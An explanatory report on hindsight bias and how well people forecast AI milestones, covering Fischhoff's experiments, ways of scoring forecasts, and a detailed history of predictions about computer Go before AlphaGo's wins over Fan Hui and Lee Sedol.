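# What was predicted before AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the AI olympiad golds, and what was said afterwards

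## Hindsight bias and the records that can check it

People often cite three results when they argue about whether artificial intelligence advances faster than expected. The first came from AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it won a five-game series against Fan Hui, the European champion, without losing a game. Fortune (2016) reported that it was the first Go computer to beat a human professional without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. The second result was GPT-3, which the company OpenAI described in May 2020. It was a language model, a program that learns to continue text, and it could attempt many new tasks after a few examples in its prompt. The third result came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems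 for school students. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's problems, which was the cutoff for a gold medal.

Some people who followed these events remember that the results were clearly coming, while others remember that nobody expected them. Their memories cannot settle how surprising the results were, because people who know an outcome tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was or to misremember their own earlier forecasts. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

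### The experiments

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, followed by four possible endings. One group read only this. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as what had happened, so most of these students learned something false. Everyone then assigned the four endings probabilities that added up to 100%, based on the passage.

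Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an ending occurred gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 33.8% probability, while those who had just read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Reading that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was largest for outcomes that had looked least likely beforehand.

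Some of that rise could be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, describe an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If the first four draws are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue, one should now think blue somewhat more likely than 50%. Similarly, someone who says today that Go was ripe for a breakthrough in 2015 may have learned something. The error is in also claiming that they saw this at the time, or would have.

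Fischhoff's other two experiments tested that claim. In one, 80 students read an ending and then answered as they would have if they had not known it. On average, they still gave the reported ending a probability 9.2 points higher than students who really had not known it. In the other, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed probabilities for it that were 8.7 points higher than the guesses of those who knew none.

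Fischhoff and Beyth tested how well people remembered forecasts they had actually made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, without warning, the researchers asked them to fill in the same questionnaire with their original numbers, reconstructing any they had forgotten. The students also marked which events they believed had happened. For those events, 67% of the students mostly overstated their original probabilities when two weeks separated the questionnaires, and 84% did so when the gap was three to six months. They were expected to understate their probabilities for events they believed had not happened, but that tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance. The bias therefore appeared mainly for events the students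 thought had happened, and people looking back on a breakthrough are also recalling their expectations of something that happened.

The students also remembered the past as less surprising than their original predictions implied. They believed that a tenth of the events they had rated as impossible had happened. But hardly any of the events they remembered rating as unlikely had happened.

### How large the effect is, and when it reverses

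Meta-analyses suggest that hindsight bias is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of .17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of .17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses roughly agree. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller shifts for real events and case histories than for almanac questions such as "how far is it from Minneapolis to Chicago".

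Direct replications of Fischhoff are more mixed. FORRT, a network for reproducible research, lists three under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two replications failed. One of them, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. Both failed replications added measures of depressive symptoms, and the wording of their null results is almost identical, so they may not be independent of each other.

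Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that Hartmut Blank and colleagues also tested researchers, asking 351 presenters of conference posters how expected their findings had been. If hindsight bias were at work, those who had written down their predictions in advance should have claimed less foresight than the rest. Blank's team found no relation (r = −.01) and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. Citing Fischhoff is therefore not enough to dismiss a computer scientist's claim to have expected a result; one has to check what the computer scientist wrote beforehand.

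Hindsight also does not always make the past look foreseeable. Roese and Vohs's *Hindsight Bias* (2012) separates false memory ("I said it would happen") from a belief in inevitability ("It had to happen") and a belief in one's own foresight ("I knew it would happen"), and one can occur without the others. In *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022) asked Canadians and Americans in mid-2020 to forecast case and death counts in six countries. Two months later the participants remembered their forecasts as closer to the real counts than they had been, though the same people rated the pandemic as something they could not have foreseen.

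A very surprising outcome may even reverse the bias. Ofir and Mazursky, in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, argue that great surprise alerts people to the gap between what they knew and what happened. In the studies that Roese and Vohs review, a surprising outcome strengthened the bias only when people had found an explanation for it. These two effects would explain errors in both directions after an AI result. Someone who has since read how the system works finds the result obvious, while someone who mainly remembers the shock may misremember it as having seemed unthinkable beforehand.

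According to the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might. The surest aid to reconstruction is a record from the time, meaning a forecast, bet, poll or remark dated before its maker knew the outcome.

### What "expected" can mean

To check a record for whether people expected a result, we need to know what they mean by "We expected it." They may mean that they thought it would happen eventually, or that they thought it would happen by about the date it did. Or they may be insiders who had seen unpublished work and already knew of the result before it was announced.

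A forecaster can be right that something will happen and wrong by decades about when. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In the cases this report covers, the event usually came earlier than expected. A Go programmer could, without contradiction, be certain that machines would win one day and be astonished that they had won already. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, makes the same point about determinists, who may believe that whatever happens was bound to happen and still be surprised by it.

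Inside knowledge can look like foresight, so predictions by insiders need to be judged separately. DeepMind kept Fan Hui's defeat quiet from October 2015 until late January 2016. During those months, an employee who knew the result and said a computer was certain to beat a professional would have been describing something that had already happened, while an outsider who said the same would have been making a bold forecast.

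### What each kind of record can establish

The most informative record is a dated probability for an event, with clear rules fixed beforehand for deciding whether it happened. A later reader can see from it what event the forecaster meant, what the deadline was, and how likely the forecaster thought the event was.

The terms of a money bet usually settle who wins, and the stake discourages bluster, but the odds give only a lower bound on how likely the bettor thought they were to win. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 breaks even at a probability of 25%. If they bet to make money, they thought their chance was higher than that, but it could have been 30% or 95%.

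A dated estimate such as "about ten years" doesn't show how confident the speaker was, so it could be a middle guess or the earliest date that seemed possible. The same problem affects a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Luke Muehlhauser (2016) describes in his study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. Of these scientists, 27% put human-level machine intelligence within twenty years and 42% put it more than fifty years away, but nobody seems to have asked them how sure they were.

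A show of hands is weaker still, because it includes only the people who happened to be in the room, and someone who thinks an event is 51% likely votes the same way as someone who thinks it is 99% likely.

Quoted remarks are the least reliable record, because they often reach us without their context and sometimes were never made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, whose author also called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky's later account of what he believed in 1970 also rests on memory, and Muehlhauser could not trace it further back than 1981. Simon's often-repeated 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do is genuine, but in the same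 passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, from operating earth-moving equipment to face-to-face service.

Forecasting sites keep the best kind of record, but a reader can still take the wrong number from it. These sites publish a crowd forecast, which combines the probabilities given by all participants and changes as news comes in. Metaculus, one of the largest such sites, uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Years later, the first number a visitor sees is often the closing forecast, the last value before the question closed. The figure to use is the last one from before the news, with its date. For Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), the closing forecast is 98%, but the question closed at 01:00 UTC on 12 March 2016, when AlphaGo had already won the first two of the five games. Similarly,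 Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) displays 90%, although the crowd stood at 30% before the Fan Hui match became known, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

### Bits of surprise and calibration

Forecasts of three such different events can be compared by measuring surprise in bits. If a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. An event given 100% yields 0 bits, one given 50% yields 1, one given 25% yields 2, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose one person gave an event 8%, another gave it 65%, and it happened. The first person's surprise is log₂(12.5), about 3.6 bits, which is between that of three and four heads in a row from a fair coin. The second person's is log₂(1.54), about 0.6 bits. For someone who had given the event 0%, the surprise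 would be infinite.

Under the logarithmic rule, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 80% can expect 0.72 bits of surprise after saying 80% and 1.34 after saying 99%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns against the simpler rule of scoring people by the probability they gave to the correct outcome, because the same person would then do best, on average, by saying 100%.

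The measure cannot show from a single event that a forecaster was badly calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts together. Among all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 8%, about 8% should happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 8% to twenty unrelated events has an 81% chance of seeing at least one of them occur. Five or more would be evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster would see that many less than 2% of the time. Fischhoff gave the example of nuclear war in the 1960s. Whether someone had put the chance at zero, 7% or 98.6%, nobody could prove the figure wrong, and events refuted only an estimate of 100%.

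A single outcome carries some evidence. When the event in the example happens, it favours the 65% forecast over the 8% forecast by a factor of about eight, which is the same 3-bit difference, so there is reason to trust the view behind the higher number more than before. But AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the olympiad golds are on the list because they happened and surprised people. The list omits breakthroughs that forecasters rated at 8% and that didn't happen. Without those, a run of low forecasts, like those some forecasters gave for an olympiad gold, makes even a well-calibrated person look poorly calibrated.

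## Go before January 2016: was a winning program a decade away?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to fence off more territory than the other, and can capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but for eighteen years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, no program beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap.

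### Why the chess recipe failed

A chess program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, then scores the position at the end of each sequence. Neither step works well in Go. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) put the average number of legal moves at about 35 in chess and 200 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore produces 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look seven moves ahead for each side.

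Scoring a position was the worse problem. In chess, a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, so adding up the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. The programmer David Fotland therefore tried to write Go knowledge into his program, The Many Faces of Go. In 1997 it contained about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic concepts, and it examined only five or ten moves a turn.

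Go programs improved quickly once their makers stopped trying to score positions. Monte Carlo tree search spread among Go programmers from 2006. It rates a move by playing many games from it with random moves for both sides and counting the wins. In *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) give the example of a move A that wins 73% of random games and a move B that wins 54%. The program plays more games from the promising moves, then chooses the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is better evidence than 7 in 10. The three researchers' program, Fuego, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun in an even game in August 2009, but on a small 9-by-9 board.

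### Ranks and handicap stones

Go learners start at about 30 kyu and progress down to 1 kyu. Stronger amateurs are ranked from 1 dan up to about 7 dan, and professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan. When two players are unequal, the weaker one may begin with extra stones on the board, and one amateur grade is worth about one stone. Professional grades are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each as a third of a stone, which puts a new professional at 6⅓ on the amateur scale and a 9-dan professional at 9. These are conventions, and ratings differ between countries and servers, so any estimate based on them can be wrong by a stone or two.

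### What AlphaGo did in October 2015

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added deep neural networks, which are layered programs that learn from examples. A policy network proposed likely moves, so the search could skip most of the 200 available. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, which provided the scoring function that Go programs had lacked. DeepMind trained the system on more than 30 million moves by human experts and then on games against itself, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

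AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that Fan Hui won two of five informal games, in which the players had less time, a detail that press accounts often left out. On the scale above, Fan Hui stood near 6⅔ dan, more than two stones below the best players. Beating a professional was therefore different from beating the world's best player, and many old forecasts don't make clear which one the forecaster meant.

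The result came out on 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published DeepMind's paper. The same day, Aja Huang (2016) sent the mailing list of Go programmers a message, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, that reported the 5–0 score.

### A hundred years, and a bet

The best-known forecast, and the least accurate, came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, he told The New York Times, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He added that it might take even longer, since a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within months. When the reporter went back to him in 2016, Hut said he had been "way off, clearly". In the 2016 article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, the reporter called the hundred-year estimate "the prevailing wisdom" of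 the time.

Go programmers were more hopeful, at least about the next step. That same year Darren Cook, a software developer, asked them and others when a program would first reach 1-dan strength. John Tromp, a Dutch 1-kyu player, thought the answers so optimistic that he wondered whether people would stake $1,000 on them. He wrote that he would "happily bet" that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

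It is unclear how much the programs had to improve. The site computer-go.info lists the strongest programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, which looks too high. At the end of that year the leading program, Handtalk, received an eleven-stone handicap against each of three trainee professionals and won two of the three games, which places it nearer 6 kyu.

Tromp and Cook settled their bet at the London Open Go Tournament in the last days of December 2010. Tromp had risen to European 2 dan and was about two stones stronger than in 1997, which made the bet harder for a program to win. Cook chose The Many Faces of Go, and Tromp won all four games. He did not face the strongest program, Zen, which had reached 3 dan on the Go server KGS in 2009. Its Japanese programmer, Yoji Ojima, had said it would not take part.

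About a year after Tromp collected his $1,000, a program beat him. American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced a best-of-five match against Zen19, a version of the program that had reached 4 to 5 dan on KGS. Members of a Go forum voted on who would win in the thread *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012). An hour before the first game, they favoured Zen19 by 16 votes to 11, and the most common guess was a 3–1 win for the program. Tromp won the first game but lost the second. He resigned the third after 65 moves, which put Zen19 ahead 2–1, as players noted in the thread. Zen19 won the match 3–1.

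Strong amateurs in the same thread disagreed widely. One wrote that no computer would beat him for the next 20 years. Another had "almost zero doubt" that one would do so within ten. A third expected that in 20 years the top programs, on the best hardware, would beat anybody.

Two months later Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, by 11 points with a five-stone handicap and then by 20 points with four stones, the American Go E-Journal reported. In *Provocative Question*, Ingo Althofer asked the forum when a professional would first need a handicap from a program. One player guessed at least five years, and another thought even a first win on equal terms was about ten years off. A third argued that real professional strength would take a new approach, because nobody had found a good way to evaluate positions. This player was right, as the value network later provided one, but gave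 no date. Althofer recalled that several programmers had expected Monte Carlo search to stop improving soon. He had believed them and was now unsure what to expect.

### The show of hands in June 2012

That summer the Association for Computing Machinery held a meeting to celebrate the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. During a panel, someone asked Ken Thompson, co-inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, when a computer would win at Go. Thompson replied that around 1980, people at a world computer chess championship had guessed when a machine would beat the human champion, and that everyone except him had been far too optimistic.

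The moderator then polled the hall, starting at 90 years and going down in steps of ten. A fair number of people raised their hands at ten years. When the moderator asked who expected it to take less than ten, one man stood up, to laughter, and said he did.

The recording doesn't support a later retelling in which a hall full of the world's leading computer scientists got it wrong and one man got it right. Some people in the hall seem to have taken "ten years" to mean "about ten years from now" and others "within ten years". AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later, so everyone who raised a hand at ten and meant "within ten" was right too. Some may have lowered their hands at "less than ten" because they took it to mean very soon. Many people never raised a hand. The hall had just heard Thompson's story, a warning against optimism, and counting down from 90 may have pulled the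 answers upwards. The hall probably leaned towards a long wait, but the show of hands doesn't give us a median.

### "Maybe ten years"

The forecasts behind the phrase "a decade away" come mostly from 2014. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". The arithmetic is odd, because ten years at that rate implies that the best program was about ten grades below the champion. Getting a gap that large requires counting each professional grade as a full step, but all nine together span less than three stones.

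In May 2014 *Wired* published an article on computer Go by Alan Levinovitz. It centred on Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone and had just taken part in Japan's yearly matches between programs and a professional (American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"*, 2014). Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom replied, "I think maybe ten years," and added, "But I do not like to make predictions" (quoted in a blog post that month, *The Mystery of Go*, 2014). Levinovitz thought even ten years might be too optimistic. He reported that almost all programmers expected computers to win eventually, while many Go players doubted it.

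Coulom was as well placed to judge as anyone outside DeepMind, and his forecast was more than eight years too long. But he gave it in one sentence when answering a journalist, qualified it with "maybe", and added a disclaimer.

Two months later Schaeffer and colleagues, who had spent years building game programs, wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Go programs had improved dramatically after 2005 but more slowly in the last few years. They predicted that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grand masters, but gave no date. They expected this to come from adding "a dash of knowledge" to Monte Carlo search.

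### Forecasts that came closer

In *Wired*, Levinovitz also cited, as a reason for caution, a forecast that proved much more accurate than Coulom's. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had likewise predicted that a program would beat the best Go players in about ten years. That pointed to 2017, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Hsu was wrong about the method, though. He preferred chess-style search and thought Monte Carlo techniques would not "play a significant role" in beating the best players, but AlphaGo used Monte Carlo search throughout.

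Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, came just as close. According to Brundage, Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength in 2011 and predicted superhuman play four years later, in 2015. Brundage also reports asking Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling answered, at a conference in early 2015, that it would take five years at most.

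Yamashita's report is better documented than Bowling's because it was a published calculation, which Brundage cites. We know Bowling's answer only from Brundage's recollection a year later, after the Fan Hui result was public, so hindsight bias could have affected it. The same is true of Brundage's report that experts on game AI had agreed, at a gathering about a year earlier, that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go.

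A public sign of the method that would work also appeared in December 2014, ten months before the Fan Hui match. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network on professional games, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki, it beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without searching ahead. *MIT Technology Review* ran the story under a headline that said neural networks "look set to thrash the best human Go players". That prediction proved right, though the headline named no year and GNU Go was much weaker than a professional.

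### One stone a year

Yamashita's kind of calculation is easy to repeat with data that were public at the time. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected several records of Go programs' strength and found that they improved by about one stone a year over three decades. Zen19's rating on KGS rose at about the same pace and was 5 dan in 2012. A mailing-list post from that time, *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, put the number of stronger active players in the United States at only 105, but added that Asia had many players far above that level.

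If the best professionals are rated 9 dan, a 5-dan program was four stones weaker. Improving by one stone a year, it would catch up in 2016. The Takemiya games give a similar date. The site computer-go.info values a handicap of n stones at n − ½, so winning with four stones against a 9-dan professional suggests a strength of about 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan, and a program of that strength would catch up around the end of 2015. Allowing for an error of one or two stones either way, the range is about 2014 to 2018.

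So the long trend pointed to roughly the right year, but by 2014 it seemed to have stalled. Zen had beaten a top professional with four stones in March 2012, and in the spring of 2014 the usual handicap for programs was still four. Applying the thirty-year average from 5½ dan in 2014 would have predicted parity in late 2017, and assuming the slower pace would last would have put it much later. Taking ten years to gain the remaining 3½ stones would mean gaining about a third of a stone a year. Coulom's guess therefore fits a belief that Monte Carlo search was running out of room to improve, which was reasonable for Monte Carlo search by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues' remark about slower progress suggests the same belief.

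This trend is also easier to pick out in hindsight. In 2013 Grace published it as one of six trends, alongside those for chess and factoring large numbers, and did not use it to predict when a program would beat the champion. Bostrom used the same rate of progress and estimated that a win was a decade away.

### The Metaculus question

The only record from before the announcement that gives a probability is a Metaculus question on whether an AI player would beat a professionally ranked human at Go in 2016. Metaculus opened it on 22 December 2015. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui two months earlier, but the forecasters did not know this.

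The crowd's forecast before the news was 30% by Astral Codex Ten's reading of the chart and about 20% by another reader's. The news therefore carried between 1.7 and 2.3 bits of surprise. When the question closed on 1 March 2016, 131 people had taken part and the forecast was 90%, with a Metaculus range of 77% to 96%. The last 10% had more to do with a dispute about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count than with doubt about the program's strength.

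In the last weeks of 2015, the Metaculus crowd expected a win much sooner than Coulom had in 2014. Their 20% or 30% chance covered a single year. If the chance were 30% every year, a win would become more likely than not within two years. At 20% a year, it would take just over three. Someone who thought it would take ten years to reach even odds, with the same chance each year, would have given 2016 only about 7%, and the news would have been 3.9 bits of surprise to them. The crowd also had more evidence than Coulom, since researchers at Facebook were by then working on a Go program with neural networks.

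The question began with 2016, but the first win came in October 2015. Nobody seems to have recorded a probability for a win by then, and the same forecasters would presumably have given a lower one.

### Hardware, team size and data

On 8 March 2016, the day before the Lee Sedol match began, Brundage argued that people had exaggerated how sudden AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui was. He accepted that the victory was impressive, but said DeepMind had put far more effort into Go than anyone before, so comparing AlphaGo with earlier programs mixed the effects of better ideas and greater effort.

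The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks fastest. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, according to computer-go.info. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. In DeepMind's own tests, extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's strength from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. A player 200 Elo points ahead should win about three games in four. Brundage estimated that with 48 CPUs and a single GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.

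Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, whereas individuals, pairs and university groups had written the earlier programs, as Grace's survey also shows. DeepMind also had a large collection of human games from KGS for AlphaGo to learn from. Other programs had begun improving faster too. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, and Facebook's program had gained two or three dan in a few months to reach a solid 5 dan. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule", but that schedule was based on small teams using small machines.

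Earlier matches played on supercomputers provide a test of the hardware part of this argument. In 2008 the French program MoGo ran on 800 nodes of a supercomputer and needed a nine-stone handicap to beat an 8-dan professional. In 2009 it used 640 processor cores against Chou Chun-hsun and won one game in four with seven stones, as a player recalled in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*. In 2012 Zen beat Takemiya with four stones, running on four networked PCs with a total of 26 cores. The opponents differed, but better software had apparently gained about three stones with a twenty-fifth of the cores.

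Grace's data also suggest that Google's computers would have made Zen stronger, but probably not as strong as a professional. Each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points to the Monte Carlo programs of 2008, but the gains shrank as the doublings continued and were smaller for clusters of separate machines.

Even on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo was much stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Facebook's program, which could use 64 GPUs but only 8 CPUs, was ranked 5 dan. Brundage himself stresses that AlphaGo's networks played at least as well without tree search as existing programs did with it. Hardware therefore explains much of the gap between a strong program and one that beat Fan Hui 5–0, but only because the networks let AlphaGo benefit from more hardware in a way that earlier programs could not.

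Go programmers looking back also saw a break from earlier progress. The computer scientist Chang-Shing Lee (2016) wrote of a "massive barrier" that other programs would have to overcome to match AlphaGo. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, plotted the best ratings on a server where programs play one another, and described slow progress up to 2012 and a "big jump" with deep learning in 2016. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph can't show how much of that jump was gradual. Still, it suggests that Yamashita's own straight-line forecast, which had come within a year of the right answer, was partly lucky, because the slowdown and the later jump roughly cancelled out.

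Brundage's point about effort holds up better. A forecaster in 2014 who knew that one of the world's richest companies would put a team of fifteen or more on Go should have predicted an earlier win. Hardly anyone wrote down a forecast that depended on the amount of effort. One exception was an anonymous commenter on *The Mystery of Go* in spring 2014, a few months after Google bought DeepMind, who estimated that the problem would take ten more years and added that this was hard to predict because the budget for Go research was so small.

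### "A decade early"

From the start, DeepMind gave a different account. Its *Nature* paper presented the win over Fan Hui as something people had thought was at least a decade away, and the press repeated this. On the day of the announcement, Le Roux (2016) reported in *Game over?* that such a win "was thought to be about a decade off". A day later, Conn (2016) wrote in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* that most AI researchers had expected to wait close to a decade. For the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo had reached the milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible".

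Some of the surprise was real. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told Conn that "we did not expect this to happen so soon". Hassabis told Le Roux that AlphaGo had been stronger against Fan Hui than DeepMind had perhaps expected. But Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts about Go. The forecasts made before the announcement included ten years from Hsu in 2007, four from Yamashita in 2011 and ten from Coulom in 2014.

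Big Think's undated summary of the *Wired* article also made Coulom's remark more definite. He had said "maybe ten years", but Big Think wrote that experts predict computer dominance is "at least 10 years out", which turned one programmer's middle guess into a minimum given by several experts.

The figure of a decade is also too high. A ten-year forecast made in May 2014 pointed to May 2024. AlphaGo first beat a professional eight and a half years before that date, and beat Lee Sedol about eight years before it. For the win over Lee to have come a full decade early, experts would have had to predict it for 2026. Hut's forecast of a hundred years and the forum member's forecast of twenty were late enough, but neither of them built Go programs. Of the Go programmers who named a date, Coulom comes closest to supporting DeepMind's claim, while Yamashita had expected the win to come a year earlier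 than it did.

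## The Lee Sedol match: what players and forecasting sites expected, and how the odds were remembered

On 27 January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui and challenged Lee Sedol to a match, which began on 9 March. Before the match, anyone could study AlphaGo's five formal games against Fan from October, but they had to guess how much it had improved since. Most Go players who gave an opinion expected Lee to win. Users of two forecasting sites collectively gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance.

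### What five months could change

A 5–0 score shows that a player is strong, but not how strong. In a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016), one member worked out that a player with an 87% chance of winning each game has an even chance of winning five in a row. A much stronger player would usually also win 5–0.

Ratings allowed a rough estimate of the October version's chances against Lee. DeepMind's paper put AlphaGo about 250 Elo points above Fan Hui, and the site GoRatings put Lee 480 points above Fan Hui, according to Kirby, another member in the thread. AlphaGo was therefore about 230 points below Lee, which implies a 21% chance of winning each game and about a 7% chance of winning at least three of five. Fan Hui's rating was based on few games (14 as of mid-February), so the true gap could have been quite different.

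By March, though, Lee would face a later version of AlphaGo. On the same figures, a gain of 230 points since October would have made the match even, and a gain of about 290 would have given AlphaGo a 65% chance. People who had seen the same games could therefore reach opposite forecasts if they differed by a few hundred points in their estimates of AlphaGo's progress, which nobody outside DeepMind had seen.

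Estimates of that progress varied widely. pookpooi, also in the thread, started from a report that AlphaGo had played at about British 3 dan in February 2015 and a guess that it had reached 9 dan by October. At that pace, it would be about 13 dan by March and would beat Lee 5–0. Even if progress slowed, pookpooi favoured AlphaGo by 3–2. Kirby started from professionals' opinion that AlphaGo would be a "scary" opponent for Lee in another two years. That meant a gain of 480 points over two years, or 100 in five months, which would have put AlphaGo at around 200th in the world. Neither of them trusted these calculations much, and just before the match Kirby was leaning towards AlphaGo.

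Another member thought the answer depended on why DeepMind had chosen October to play Fan Hui. If the team had trained AlphaGo until it stopped improving, the program had little left to gain. If Google had wanted to get ahead of Facebook's Go program, the March version might be far stronger.

In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* (2016), Anders Kierulf, an amateur 3-dan, was confident that the October version of AlphaGo was weaker than Lee. It sometimes copied standard patterns where they didn't fit, and it seemed to undervalue the initiative. DeepMind could not easily correct such a mistake, because adding one position to the 30 million that AlphaGo had learned from would barely change its play. But the team could train the value network on 100 million positions, add a library of openings and use more computers. Kierulf expected "a different beast in March" but still predicted that Lee would win the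 match, losing a game or two.

DeepMind's own behaviour was also evidence. It had picked the opponent and the date, and Google was offering a $1 million prize. David Silver, a leading member of the AlphaGo team, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that "we'll be very disappointed if we lose the match in March". Silver knew how the program was progressing, so his confidence was some evidence for outsiders, although a developer has reasons to sound confident anyway. The prize was weaker evidence because, as Uberdude remarked, a million dollars was "pocket change" to Google.

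### What the players expected

Lee Sedol predicted on 22 February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reported that he thought AlphaGo had been slightly weaker than him in October and had not had enough time to improve. But he said the result of a match in a year or two would be "really hard to guess".

Lee became more cautious on 8 March, the day before the first game, after hearing Demis Hassabis explain how AlphaGo worked. According to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016), he said that the program seemed able to imitate human intuition "a little bit" and that the match might not end with the score he had predicted. He still expected to win, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reported that he thought human intuition was still hard for AI to match.

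Kirby recalled an interview in which Lee put his chance of winning any one game at about 80%. That would give Lee a 33% chance of winning 5–0 and a 41% chance of winning 4–1, and AlphaGo a 6% chance of winning the match. AlphaGo's 6% is close to the 7% calculated from ratings for the October version, so Lee's confidence made sense if he expected to face a program about as strong as that version.

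Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance of winning. When she first heard of the challenge, she thought the challengers had no idea how strong Lee Sedol was. Then she heard more about AlphaGo and was "amazed how strong it was". Lee Sedol also raised his opinion of the program after learning more about it than the published games showed.

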